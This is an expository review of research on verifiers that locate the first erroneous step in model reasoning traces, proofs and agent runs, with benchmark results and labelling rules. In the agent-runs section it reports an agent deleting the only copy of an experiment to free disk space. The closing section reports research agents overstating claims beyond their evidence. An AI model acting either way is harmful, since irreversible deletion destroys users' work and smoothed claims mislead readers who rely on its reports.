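Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, designed a method for finding where an error enters. They call it Progression-aware Reasoning Origin, or PRO (it is unrelated to PRO-Step). It uses only prompts, and works as follows:

1. A forward check tests whether each step follows from the problem and the steps already accepted.
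2. An outgoing check tests whether the step is a valid basis for the next one. It uses only the problem and those two steps.
3. If a step passes the forward check but fails the outgoing one, the critic breaks it and the next step into smaller pieces and looks again. Sometimes the disagreement disappears.
4. The first step that fails the forward check, or whose disagreement remains, is where the error shows.
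5. A separate prompt uses the whole trace to list possible sources, and the step from stage 4 always stays on the list of up to five.
6. The model rewrites each candidate and repeats the checks on the new version. A final prompt ranks the candidates, taking into account their order and the results of the rewrites.

On the Hubble trace, step 1 would pass the forward check if the critic didn't have the launch date. It would fail the outgoing check, because a 1992 launch doesn't fit with three years in orbit by 1993. Steps 1 and 2 would then both be candidates. Changing 1992 to 1990 makes them agree, but so does changing "more than three years" to "about a year", which is false. The rewrites therefore don't show which step is wrong, and the ranking prompt has to rely on the order of the steps or on the correct launch date.

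The egg sum is harder for PRO. Its first step, three trays of 12 eggs, is correct but doesn't support 3 × 12 = 38, so step 1 fails the outgoing check and the search stops one step too early. Rewriting step 2 to give 36 doesn't restore agreement, because step 3 still subtracts from 38. PRO would have to choose step 2 in its final ranking despite both results.

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that adding the outgoing check never moves the stopping point later. This would be true of any extra test that can reject a step, and stopping earlier isn't always more accurate. In their experiment with Qwen2.5-32B on school mathematics, forward checks alone found the first error in 56.3% of flawed traces. Adding the outgoing check and the finer look, without the choice among candidates, reduced this to 44.9%. The full method reached 68.1%, so the last two stages seem essential.

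The table compares PRO with GoV (Graph of Verification), an earlier method that checks blocks of steps in order. Each cell gives GoV's result first and PRO's second.

| Model | School maths: first errors found | School maths: sound traces accepted | Medicine: first errors found | Medicine: sound traces accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1%, 68.1% | 94.8%, 94.3% | 27.6%, 40.0% | 81.8%, 71.1% |
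| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0%, 76.8% | 97.4%, 90.7% | 28.9%, 38.2% | 80.4%, 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7%, 80.7% | 95.3%, 95.3% | 33.8%, 42.2% | 59.1%, 48.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.6%, 70.5% | 93.3%, 92.8% | 12.4%, 27.1% | 88.4%, 86.7% |

On school mathematics, the two methods are nearly tied, but PRO requires many more model calls. Checking the steps in order is a good choice for short arithmetic problems, because they have few steps that could raise a false alarm and each calculation is easy to verify.

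PRO found 8 to 15 percentage points more of the first errors in medical traces, but it also rejected more sound traces with every model. In an arithmetic task of adjustable depth, PRO did better relative to GoV as the reasoning got longer. GoV scored 99.4 and PRO 98.4 at depth 2, while GoV scored 46.6 and PRO 56.5 at depth 8. This fits the idea that an error's source is harder to find when the error has more steps to spread through, although PRO's extra calls may also have helped.

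One medical trace explains the cause of a ten-year-old boy's diabetes. The annotated error is an unsupported causal claim in step 2, and the next two steps are plausible. Step 5 then refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a diuretic. GoV selected step 5 and PRO selected step 2. PRO's outgoing check compares only neighbouring steps, so the whole-trace list of candidates probably contributed more to identifying step 2. It is unclear how the claim in step 2 would have led to the wrong substance in step 5, so the two errors may be separate.

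### Splitting a proof into modules

Long proofs are hard to check step by step because a line may depend on a definition several pages earlier. In formal languages such as Lean, every assumption is explicit, so a computer can check the proof, but translating research mathematics into them can take months or years. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) instead have a model rewrite the proof in ordinary language as separate modules. Each module contains its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them.

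A critic checks each module separately. It assumes that any other modules cited there are correct, but must confirm that their premises hold where the argument uses them. Another prompt is then used to pick out the serious objections and match them to steps in the original proof. The process runs several times, and a flag in any run counts.

In one olympiad solution, an early result shows that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later argument wrongly treats this as proof that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample, since it contains no such pair but its members have different signs. The critic identified the mistake when it was given the early result next to the argument that cited it.

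Barkallah and colleagues compared the method with whole-proof critique, using the same model and the same number of runs:

- On the olympiad-level solutions in Hard2Verify, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but splitting the proof into modules led to 28% fewer false flags per proof.
- On 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error, modules found more of the known errors, but both methods missed roughly 40% of them even after eight runs.
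- On 16 research-level proofs by AI systems, one run with modules found 66% of the 24 errors that expert referees had identified, compared with 54% for whole-proof critique. Precision was almost the same, at 77% and 76%. The gain amounts to about three errors.

Part of the improvement seems to come from writing out the premises. On Hard2Verify, critics that judged the rewritten proof in a single call still did better than critics that judged the original. Judging the original steps one at a time worked worse than the full method, whether or not the critic also saw the rest of the solution.

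Like claim extraction, the translation can introduce a mistake or fix one in the original. An optional loop compares the modules with the original and repairs any differences. Repeating the whole process also increases false alarms. If each run wrongly rejected a sound proof 5% of the time, and the runs were independent, at least one of eight runs would reject it 34% of the time.

A proof can also fail when each part looks sound. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a multi-agent system for mathematical research, checks each section and then checks the assembled document for missing cases, changes in notation, results used under the wrong assumptions, and a conclusion that doesn't match the problem. If one section misuses another, the report lists both sections. For a long proof, the best approach is probably to check each section and then read the whole.

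### Combining prompts

Naik and colleagues found two common reasons why critics accept wrong proofs. Some critics repeat the faulty argument and agree with it. Others supply a missing justification themselves, then judge the proof as if the justification had been there. One of their prompts uses the second tendency by telling the critic to repair the proof, then reject it if it needed any real repairs.

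Claude Code, an AI coding agent, searched for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. A set of 12 prompts caught all but a few, while the strictest single prompt caught 108. But these prompts wrongly rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so a second search aimed for a better balance. The resulting method makes 12 calls, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones, such as one for checking how the proof uses theorems. A proof passes if at least eight calls accept it.

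The vote tolerates some false alarms. If each call wrongly rejected a sound proof 20% of the time, and the calls were independent, the vote would reject it about 7% of the time. Rejecting after any single objection would raise that to 93%. But the vote also accepts a flawed proof if only four of the 12 calls flag the error. *Stellar Colosseum* instead rejects a proof for one concrete fatal defect, however many reviewers accept it.

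The headline gains are up to 9.1% in balanced accuracy and 15.9% in *self-consistency*, the share of proofs that get the same verdict three times in a row. On one dataset, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly more than the headline gain, and its self-consistency rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

This vote judges the whole proof without locating errors. The *Reasoning Jury* system instead combines judgments about individual steps. Several critics each list the steps they flag as wrong, with evidence, and another model call checks and merges the lists. Combining critics helped mainly by catching errors that a single critic had missed.

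### Instability inside a trace

The model that wrote the trace can also provide clues to where it might be wrong. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, add a little random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens as they enter the model. They do this 20 times and measure how much the log probability of each token varies:

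score of token t = variance of log P(token t | noisy earlier tokens)

Each sentence gets the score of its highest-scoring token. A faster version calculates the direction of change that would make the whole response less probable, makes one small change in that direction, and measures how far each token's log probability falls.

In one puzzle, Alice, the right midfielder, swaps positions with Claire, the goalkeeper. The model wrongly wrote that Claire was now the left midfielder. With noise, the probability of "left" fell from 0.773 to 0.696, while "right" rose from 0.222 to 0.295. Later, the model began a sentence with "At", where "After" or "Now" would have worked just as well. "At" had a probability of only 0.252, so token probability alone would have flagged it instead of "left", but its probability barely changed under noise.

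Wen and colleagues tested the faster version on flawed answers by three small open models. The most unstable tenth of the sentences included the first wrong one in 34% to 45% of the answers, depending on the model and subject. Ranking sentences by token probability instead lowered this to 15% to 27%. The most unstable fifth included the first error in only 50% to 59% of the answers. The method also did poorly on false claims in biographies, where measuring agreement across samples worked much better.

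Some unstable steps are correct. Wen and colleagues use the term *fragile correct step* for a step that is correct in the trace but often goes wrong when the model rewrites it from the same point. They looked for these steps in 100 responses that had no wrong steps and answered questions on which the model's answers often disagreed, and they regenerated each flagged sentence ten times. The riskiest sentence in the top tenth went wrong 19% to 31% of the time on average, compared with 10% to 22% when they chose sentences by token probability. Flagging such a step is a false alarm for a reader who only wants to find mistakes, but a useful warning for someone deciding whether to rely on the model for similar problems.

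The faster version added 0.28 seconds to an average generation time of 12.79 seconds, but it needs access to the model's embeddings and gradients. The scores also only rank sentences within a response, so a tenth of the sentences will rank as the most unstable even if the response is perfect. It therefore makes sense to look first for signs that the answer is wrong. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, predicted wrong final answers from how uncertainty changes over a trace. Uncertainty tended to fall more steeply and less evenly in correct traces. The AUROC reached 0.807 on school mathematics, and 0.801 after only 300 tokens. This can help choose which traces to inspect, but it doesn't locate the wrong step.

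### Traces that explore and backtrack

Reasoning models often try an idea, abandon it and start again, so the first wrong step may not affect the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to map the links between steps in 1,260 traces. In the reasoning models' traces, 79.6% of the wrong steps didn't feed into a final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct one, and 14.4% fed into a wrong one. These figures are approximate because the automatic links had an F1 of only 0.65 against human annotation, and a missing link can make a wrong step look as if it didn't affect the answer.

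A step can also be false on purpose. In a proof by contradiction, the writer assumes something untrue and shows that it leads to an impossible result. A critic that judges each statement separately could flag the assumption and everything that follows from it.

For these traces, it is better to look for the error the model never recovered from. The prompt in *InT* (2026) counts an error only if it invalidates the current line of reasoning and no later step corrects or disputes it. A critic needs the whole trace to apply this test, so a stepwise critic, which isn't given the later steps, can't use it. The prompt should also require that the final answer depends on the error, because a model can abandon a bad idea without saying it was wrong.

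Mapping the links would answer that question more directly, but it takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues use a separate model call to find the links into each step, and one model's traces for competition problems averaged 456 steps. A model's comments on its own work are a clue that takes less computation to use. Steps were correct 78.1% of the time when the reasoning models commented on them favourably, 66.2% when the comment was uncertain and 45.6% when it was negative.

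## How often verifiers name the right step

Verifiers now correctly identify the first wrong step in most flawed solutions to school math problems, but in fewer than a third of long software tasks attempted by AI agents. Part of the gap comes from the difficulty of the material, and much of the rest from how researchers label errors, what they show the verifier, and which of its answers they count as correct.

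### ProcessBench and its F1

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four sets: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly olympiad problems). A verifier must return the number of the earliest wrong step or report that there is no error. Zheng and colleagues give no credit for naming a neighbouring step, so the boundaries between steps matter. Some of the original solutions had a line break after every fragment and others had hardly any, so the team used a language model to redo the breaks before experts labelled the steps.

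The score combines two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names the exact first error, and b is the share of sound solutions that it passes. A verifier that passes everything has a = 0 and b = 1. The plain average would be 0.5, but F1 is 0.

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 ProcessBench solutions. The model identified the first wrong step in 85 of the 100 flawed solutions and came within one step of it in 94. It correctly accepted 97 of the 100 error-free ones. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of 0.85 and 0.97, is about 0.91.

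The 85% was measured under favourable conditions, since all 200 solutions came from the two easier sets and the prompt included a reference solution and the correct answer. With a sample of 100 flawed solutions, the margin of error is roughly 77% to 91%. In a second check, Theron marked the first errors by hand in 30 traces by two small models, without seeing Opus's labels, and chose the same step as Opus in 28.

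False alarms would still be a problem where errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 similar traces contained errors, only a little over half of the steps this verifier flagged would be real first errors.

Theron used Opus to test whether small models detect their own errors while writing. Four open models stated their confidence after each step, and their average confidence at the first wrong step was still 95% or more. Among steps at the same position in a trace, their confidence distinguished right steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56.

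The scores in the original ProcessBench paper are out of date. The best open model in 2024, QwQ-32B-Preview, was about as good as GPT-4o and worse than o1-mini. Researchers still use the test to compare small PRMs. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compares several, and the older Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the best overall score, helped by a lot of extra training on step labels.

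### Different kinds of error

A single F1 score doesn't show which kinds of error a verifier misses. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions to introduce one of eight kinds of fault, such as a contradiction, a missing condition or a circular argument. A ninth category contains different correct solutions to the same problem, to test whether a verifier wrongly rejects an unfamiliar method. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 labelled steps.

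On PRMBench, the largest Qwen PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 79 out of 100 on confident false statements but only 50 on redundant steps. The benchmark counts redundant steps as faults even when they are true, so a PRM that has learned to detect false statements is unlikely to reject them. The best model in 2025, a Gemini 2 reasoning model, scored 68.8 overall, compared with 83.8 for people.

Inserting errors lets researchers choose the type, but these errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own. The labels are also imperfect, as volunteers who checked a tenth of the cases accepted just over 92% of the changes as correct.

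### Olympiad solutions by stronger models

*Hard2Verify* uses natural errors from some of the strongest models of 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a verifier can't just compare the last line with a memorized answer. Experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, and marked 42% of the steps as wrong.

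Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which had an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench, scored 37.3 at finding the first error here. Many weaker verifiers passed nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of 2.5 and a plain average of 49.4, so it must have passed about 98% of the sound solutions and located the first error in about 1% of the flawed ones.

GPT-5 did best, with F1 scores of 89.5 at deciding whether a solution contained any error, 85.8 at judging every step and 69.7 at naming the first error. The first task is more forgiving because flagging any step, even a correct one, is enough to reject a flawed solution.

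### Physics with and without the answer

Many tests give the verifier the correct final answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured how much this helps. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write a numbered solution to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning.

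The labels came from physicists, who annotated 174 of the traces, and from two language models, which debated the errors in all of them. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

Eight critics read the traces, first without the correct answer and then with it in the prompt. On average, they named the exact first error in 26.1% of the flawed traces without the answer and 37.9% with it. Their balanced accuracy at deciding whether a trace contained any error rose by more, from 63.7% to 79.6%.

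That larger gain came from comparing final answers with the correct ones. A program that flags every trace with a wrong final answer would have a balanced accuracy of 88.8% on this set without reading the reasoning. When the prompt included the correct answer, the critics flagged 30 percentage points more of the traces with wrong answers, but 8 points fewer of the flawed traces with right answers. There were only 24 traces of the second kind, so the true change for them could be zero.

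Critics who saw the answer were also more likely to flag a step after the first error, doing so in 35% of flawed traces, up from 21%. They may have worked backwards from the wrong conclusion and stopped before reaching the first error. Critics did best when they committed to a judgment before seeing the answer, which raised the rate of exact location to 41.8%. Showing them the trace one step at a time, without the answer, lowered it to 19.6%.

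These averages include some weak critics. Without the answer, Claude Fable 5 flagged 73% of the flawed traces and passed 96% of the sound ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 77% and passed 82%. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97% of the flawed traces but also 92% of the sound ones. Flagging a trace is easier than naming the right step, so Fable 5 located at most 73% of the first errors.

### When the reference answer is wrong

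In a second experiment, Yeadon's team used traces with wrong answers and told seven of the critics that each wrong answer was correct. The share of traces the critics flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a critic without the answer had already found the exact first error. Given the false answer, critics passed the trace in 98 of those cases.

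Stronger critics were just as vulnerable. Fable 5's flagging rate on these traces fell from 83% with no answer to 19% with the false answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 84% to 27%.

The team also tried the reverse, pairing each of 50 sound traces with a false answer that contradicted it. Flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new flags, the critic marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong instead of pointing out that the conclusion didn't match the given answer. A reader would see a specific objection to a step that had nothing wrong with it.

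This can happen without deliberate manipulation. While choosing their questions, Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 and found that the official answers to 16 were incorrect or made no physical sense. A developer who wants to know how well a verifier checks reasoning should therefore also test it without giving it the answer, and report separate results for traces that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

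### Proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare, so the verifier has to judge the argument. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 888 undergraduate- and doctoral-level proofs written by language models. Experts marked where each invalid proof failed and explained why. Another model then compared each verifier's explanation with the experts' analysis, and its scoring agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

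The table shows how the results changed when a verifier also had to give a sound explanation and find the error. F1 combines the rates for valid and invalid proofs.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason | F1, including reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.9 |
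| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 51.0 |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections failed when its reasons were graded too. Someone who used its explanation in those cases to repair the proof could easily have changed the wrong part.

The balance of errors also differed between the models. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 invalid ones. In nearly all of the wrong rejections, it treated a customary omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller open model, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. For both models, almost 90% of the invalid proofs they accepted contained faulty reasoning or were incomplete.

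Models that write better proofs aren't always better at checking them. On 31 doctoral-level problems, skill at writing proofs correlated strongly with rejecting invalid ones (0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but only weakly with overall F1 (0.21), because some of the models that wrote the best proofs rejected too many valid ones.

These proofs are harder to judge than a random sample, because Kong and colleagues ran a verifier on each one several times and dropped those that always got the same verdict. Specialised training helped with the remaining proofs. Their own verifier, which they trained from the same Intern model, reached an F1 of 82.1 on 94 proofs kept out of its training, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. These scores measure only the verdicts. The verifier accepts a proof only if all eight of its runs accept it.

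### Agent runs

When an agent makes a mistake, the evidence may be in a file or a program's output rather than in its written reasoning. *CatchBench* tested eleven language models on finding the decisive mistake in 126 failed runs. GPT-5.5 did best, naming the right step in 45.2% of runs, compared with 11.9% for random guessing. In separate tests, the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%.

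Every run in that task had failed, which makes it easier because the models never had to recognise a sound run. But the prompt cut each step off after 1,500 characters, which makes the task harder because it could hide the relevant part of a long program output.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six models on software runs that averaged 28 steps and computer-use runs that averaged 33. The best accuracy at locating the first mistake was 26.8% on software and 32.3% on computer use, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. Random guessing would find only a few percent of first mistakes in runs of this length, so the models did find useful evidence.

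In these runs, a mistake made the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. By the end, a verifier may find many wrong steps that all stem from one earlier decision. Checking whether the run succeeded doesn't always reveal the problem. To free disk space, one agent deleted a directory that held the only copy of a long experiment. It then completed its task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

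Rahman and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier, Scout, on labelled runs. It located first mistakes better than the six larger models, including on scientific tasks that weren't in its training data. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each task, an agent's success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software test.

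*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses shorter runs and scores models separately on judging each step and on finding the first error. It contains 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs, each labelled by people as helpful, neutral or wrong. Neutral steps include opening a reasonable web address that turns out not to work. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps but got the first error right in only 65.8% of runs. The second figure also includes runs that the model correctly recognised as having no errors, so its accuracy on flawed runs alone could be quite different. Models often labelled neutral steps as helpful, perhaps because it only becomes clear later whether a search or a partial plan was useful.

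### How far people agree

Some of a verifier's apparent errors come from uncertain labels. Before the main physics study, six annotators independently marked 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether there was an error, but only 43% on the exact step. Allowing a difference of one step raised this to 64%. In the main study, the physicists and the debating models chose the same step in 51% of the traces where both found an error.

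An annotator scored against another annotator's labels would have got about 43% on the exact step. The critics' average of 38% with the correct answer looks less poor by comparison. The comparison is rough because the pilot used different questions and the final labels combined several opinions.

Giving credit for a neighbouring step also makes lucky guesses more common, so it doesn't solve the problem. When the critics didn't have the answer, it raised their average score by 11 points, but it raised the score for placing the same flags at random by 14.

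Agreement was higher on ProcessBench, but it fell as the problems got harder. The first three experts agreed on 67% of the flawed solutions to grade-school problems and 48% of the flawed solutions to Omni-MATH problems. For sound solutions, they agreed on 96% and 80%. These percentages exclude the solutions that the team discarded, mostly for lack of agreement, so agreement on the full set was lower.

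Annotators can agree on most individual steps and still disagree somewhere in most runs. Two annotators for AgentProcessBench gave a step the same label 89.1% of the time. Runs averaged 8.5 steps, so if disagreements were independent across steps, the two would agree on every step in only about 37% of runs. The annotators had also seen labels suggested by three language models. When Fan and colleagues had new annotators relabel 100 runs without these suggestions, 84.1% of the new step labels matched the originals.

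Rahman's annotators agreed fairly well on which step was the first mistake, with a chance-corrected score of 0.73. Their narrow definition of a mistake may have helped. They marked a step only if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that led away from any solution.

### How labelling rules change the answer

Even annotators who agree about the facts can choose different steps if their rules differ. Suppose the egg problem asks how many eggs are left over after the farm fills its boxes. The correct answer is 2, and a model writes:

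1. As a rough guess, 3 × 10 = 33, but an exact count would be better.
2. Three trays of 12 hold 36 eggs.
3. After the sale, 36 − 10 = 24 eggs remain.
4. Packing 24 eggs in sixes leaves none over.

Step 1 contains a false calculation that the model never uses. Step 3 causes the wrong answer, and step 4 follows correctly from it.

| Rule | How it applies to this trace |
|---|---|
| Mark the earliest false statement, even if the model later abandons or repairs it (Yeadon and colleagues) | Step 1 |
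| Mark every wrong step and every step that depends on one (*Hard2Verify*) | Steps 1, 3 and 4 |
| Separate fatal errors from minor ones (Kong and colleagues) | Step 3 is fatal, step 1 is minor |

A verifier that names step 3 counts as wrong under the first rule, as finding one of three wrong steps under the second, and as finding the fatal error under the third. A person correcting the answer would want to know about step 3, while someone checking every statement before publication would also want to know about step 1.

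Exploration caused the most discussion in the physics pilot. Yeadon's team decided that trying an approach and dropping it isn't an error, but that a false statement made along the way is. Of the 24 traces with a right answer and flawed reasoning, eight had an error that the model repaired or made in an abandoned attempt. When the critics weren't given the correct answer, they flagged an average of 45% of those eight. If such errors were forgiven, those correct flags would count as false alarms.

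Only two of the 24 had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer. In one, the question was whether adding a mute to the bridge of a violin raises or lowers the resonance frequency. The model argued that the frequency falls because the amplitude decreases. The frequency does fall, but because the mute adds mass.

Missing explanations also cause disagreement. ProcessBench counts a step as wrong if it leaves out a justification that the solution needs, and *Hard2Verify* gives no credit for a result that the solution hasn't properly supported. Yeadon's rules allow a plausible statement without a proof unless it is false. GPT-5.5's strictness about omissions would therefore lower its score less on ProcessBench and *Hard2Verify* than on Yeadon's test.

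Rules about whether later steps inherit an earlier error affect accuracy over all steps more than accuracy at finding the first error. If an error in step 3 of a ten-step proof makes all later steps wrong, a verifier that first detects an error at step 5 can still label eight of the ten steps correctly, but it gets no credit for finding the first error. This may be part of the reason GPT-5 scored 86 on all steps in *Hard2Verify* but 70 on the first error.

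Fan's team marks steps that depend on a mistake as wrong only until the agent corrects the mistake or starts an unrelated part of the task. They tested whether this rule helps a verifier choose the best of eight attempts at a research task. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode, dropping the rule lowered the success rate from 64.2% to 50.9%. Without reasoning, dropping it raised the rate from 49.1% to 52.8%, perhaps because the rule can lead a verifier that misjudges one step to misjudge later ones too.

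### Why results differ so much between tasks

Comparing scores from different tests is unreliable because the tests differ in several ways at once. Opus 5.5's 85% comes from short solutions to fairly easy problems, with the reference solution in the prompt. The critics' 26% comes from hard physics problems without the answer, and it is an average across weak and strong models. So the gap between the two scores doesn't show how much harder physics is than mathematics.

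Comparisons within a study are more informative. On the 19 flawed physics traces where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all agreed on the step, the critics' accuracy was 38% without the answer and 63% with it. On the full set, it was 26% without the answer and 38% with it. Clearer labels probably explain some of the higher accuracy on the 19 traces, but errors that everyone places at the same step are also likely to be easier to find.

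Task difficulty also has a large effect, especially on small models. Fan's team used two sets of tasks that involve looking things up, HotpotQA and the harder GAIA. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning correctly identified the first error in 70% of HotpotQA runs and 53% of GAIA runs. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, accuracy fell from 59% to 29%.

How often a verifier names the right step also depends on which model wrote the trace. ProcessBench uses solutions by open models from 2024 and earlier, which often made errors in the first few steps. The stronger models in *Hard2Verify* usually began correctly and went wrong later, so a verifier had more preceding steps to keep track of.

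For these reasons, a verifier's published score is a poor guide to how well it will do on other traces. It is safer to test the verifier on traces of the same kind and length as those it will check, with the same information in the prompt as it will have in use and a written rule about repaired and inherited errors. A hundred flawed traces would be enough to estimate how often it correctly names the first error, to within about ten percentage points, and a separate set of sound traces would show how often it raises false alarms.

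## Scoring relevance and choosing which segments to flag

A system needs more than a truth score to choose which segments to flag, because a false sentence may not affect what the reader wants to do, and even accurate sentences can waste the reader's time. It also helps to know whether a segment is relevant, how badly an error in it would distort the conclusion, and how many false claims the reader can tolerate in the unflagged segments.

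### Separate scores for relevance and truth

In 2023, developers usually trained chatbots on human feedback by having people choose between whole answers. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) instead had people mark what was wrong and where. The answers came from T5-large, a small model that answered questions using supplied passages. Annotators rarely agreed on the exact boundaries of an error but agreed fairly well on which sentence or part of a sentence contained it. The team used those larger units and trained a separate scorer for each kind of error.

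| Kind of error | Unit | Accuracy of the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 69.6% |
| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 70.9%, at picking the more complete of two answers |

A scorer trained on overall preferences picked the answer people preferred only 57.2% of the time, perhaps because it is harder to judge which answer is better overall than which is more complete.

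During training, a unit received +1 if its scorer found no error and −1 if it found one. The team multiplied these rewards by 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for truth. For example, a true sentence whose second half is off topic would receive 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.5. The team added the completeness score, weighted by 0.3, at the end of the answer.

People preferred the resulting answers to those of a model trained on overall preferences in 30.5% of cases and preferred the other model's answers in 24.5%, with the rest tied. These answers contained fewer false statements and left out less. This training barely improved relevance, while training on overall preferences made it worse.

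The three rewards also conflicted. Without the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer because the model copied large parts of the passages. Removing the factual reward made answers shorter and increased the number of invented facts. Raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the share of text that the scorer rated as relevant from 51% to 64%, but the share of sentences rated as factual fell from 82% to 76%.

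Relevance is also hard to define. Wu and colleagues looked at 20 of the relevance scorer's mistakes, and all involved background information. Readers differ in whether they want background, so a single relevance score can't suit everyone.

The later paper *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines relevance and truth in one set of labels, for questions that require facts from several documents. Its verifier labels each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only "supported" counts as a success. This is simple to apply, but developers need to keep the original labels if they want to know why an answer failed, because irrelevant and false claims need different fixes.

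### Redundant steps

In reasoning, the closest equivalent to an irrelevant claim is a redundant step, which Song and colleagues define as one that a solver could remove without affecting the correctness of the solution. They treat circular reasoning, which returns to an earlier step, as a separate category.

Suppose one step in a solution to the egg problem correctly calculates 3 × 12 = 36, and the next step is "36 is also 6 × 6." The second step is valid, but it is redundant if no later step uses it. Unlike validity, which depends on the steps before, redundancy depends largely on the steps after. A PRM that scores each step as it appears can detect a repetition, but it can't determine whether a later step will use a new result.

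This may help explain the low scores on PRMBench, the test by Song and colleagues. Fourteen open PRMs averaged 50.5 out of 100 on redundant steps and 52.9 on circular ones, compared with 60.0 on the four categories of false or inconsistent steps. People scored 80.2, 81.7 and 84.3, respectively. ReasonEval-7B scored highest of the PRMs on redundancy, at 61.0, but only 50.1 on circular reasoning. Open general models prompted as critics averaged 51.0 on redundancy, although DeepSeek-R1 reached 63.0 on a smaller sample.

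A redundancy flag is useful to a developer who wants shorter traces, but it is a false alarm for a reader looking for mistakes. Some redundant steps are helpful, such as repeating a calculation by another method to check it. It therefore makes sense to score redundancy separately rather than let it lower the validity score.

### Grading a claim by the repair it needs

A claim in a research report can also be much stronger than the evidence as a whole justifies, even if it has some support in its sources. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this *smoothing* and grade it from 1 to 5 according to the smallest repair that would make the claim faithful to the evidence.

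The method, SmoothScore, first extracts a report's main conclusions, typically four to eight. For each conclusion, it searches every cited document, using one prompt to find supporting evidence and another to find anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion. The system groups the findings by topic, and GPT-5 then gives the score. The table shows the scale and the results for three research agents on 65 questions about AI research.

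| Score | Repair | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 37.0% | 19.1% | 1.6% |
| 2 | Add a caveat; the conclusion stays the same | 34.1% | 29.4% | 5.1% |
| 3 | Change the scope, comparison or confidence | 25.7% | 47.9% | 58.1% |
| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the whole conclusion | 3.2% | 3.6% | 34.8% |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

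One claim that scored 5 was about federated distillation, a way for institutions to train models together without pooling their data. The report claimed that the method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differing data across institutions while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the evidence, the method reduces both problems, but results still get worse as the data differ more, and attacks on privacy remain possible. A check that required only some supporting evidence could have passed this claim.

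The scale measures how much a mistake damages the main conclusion. A mistake in an example or a side remark doesn't raise the score unless correcting it would change what the reader concludes.

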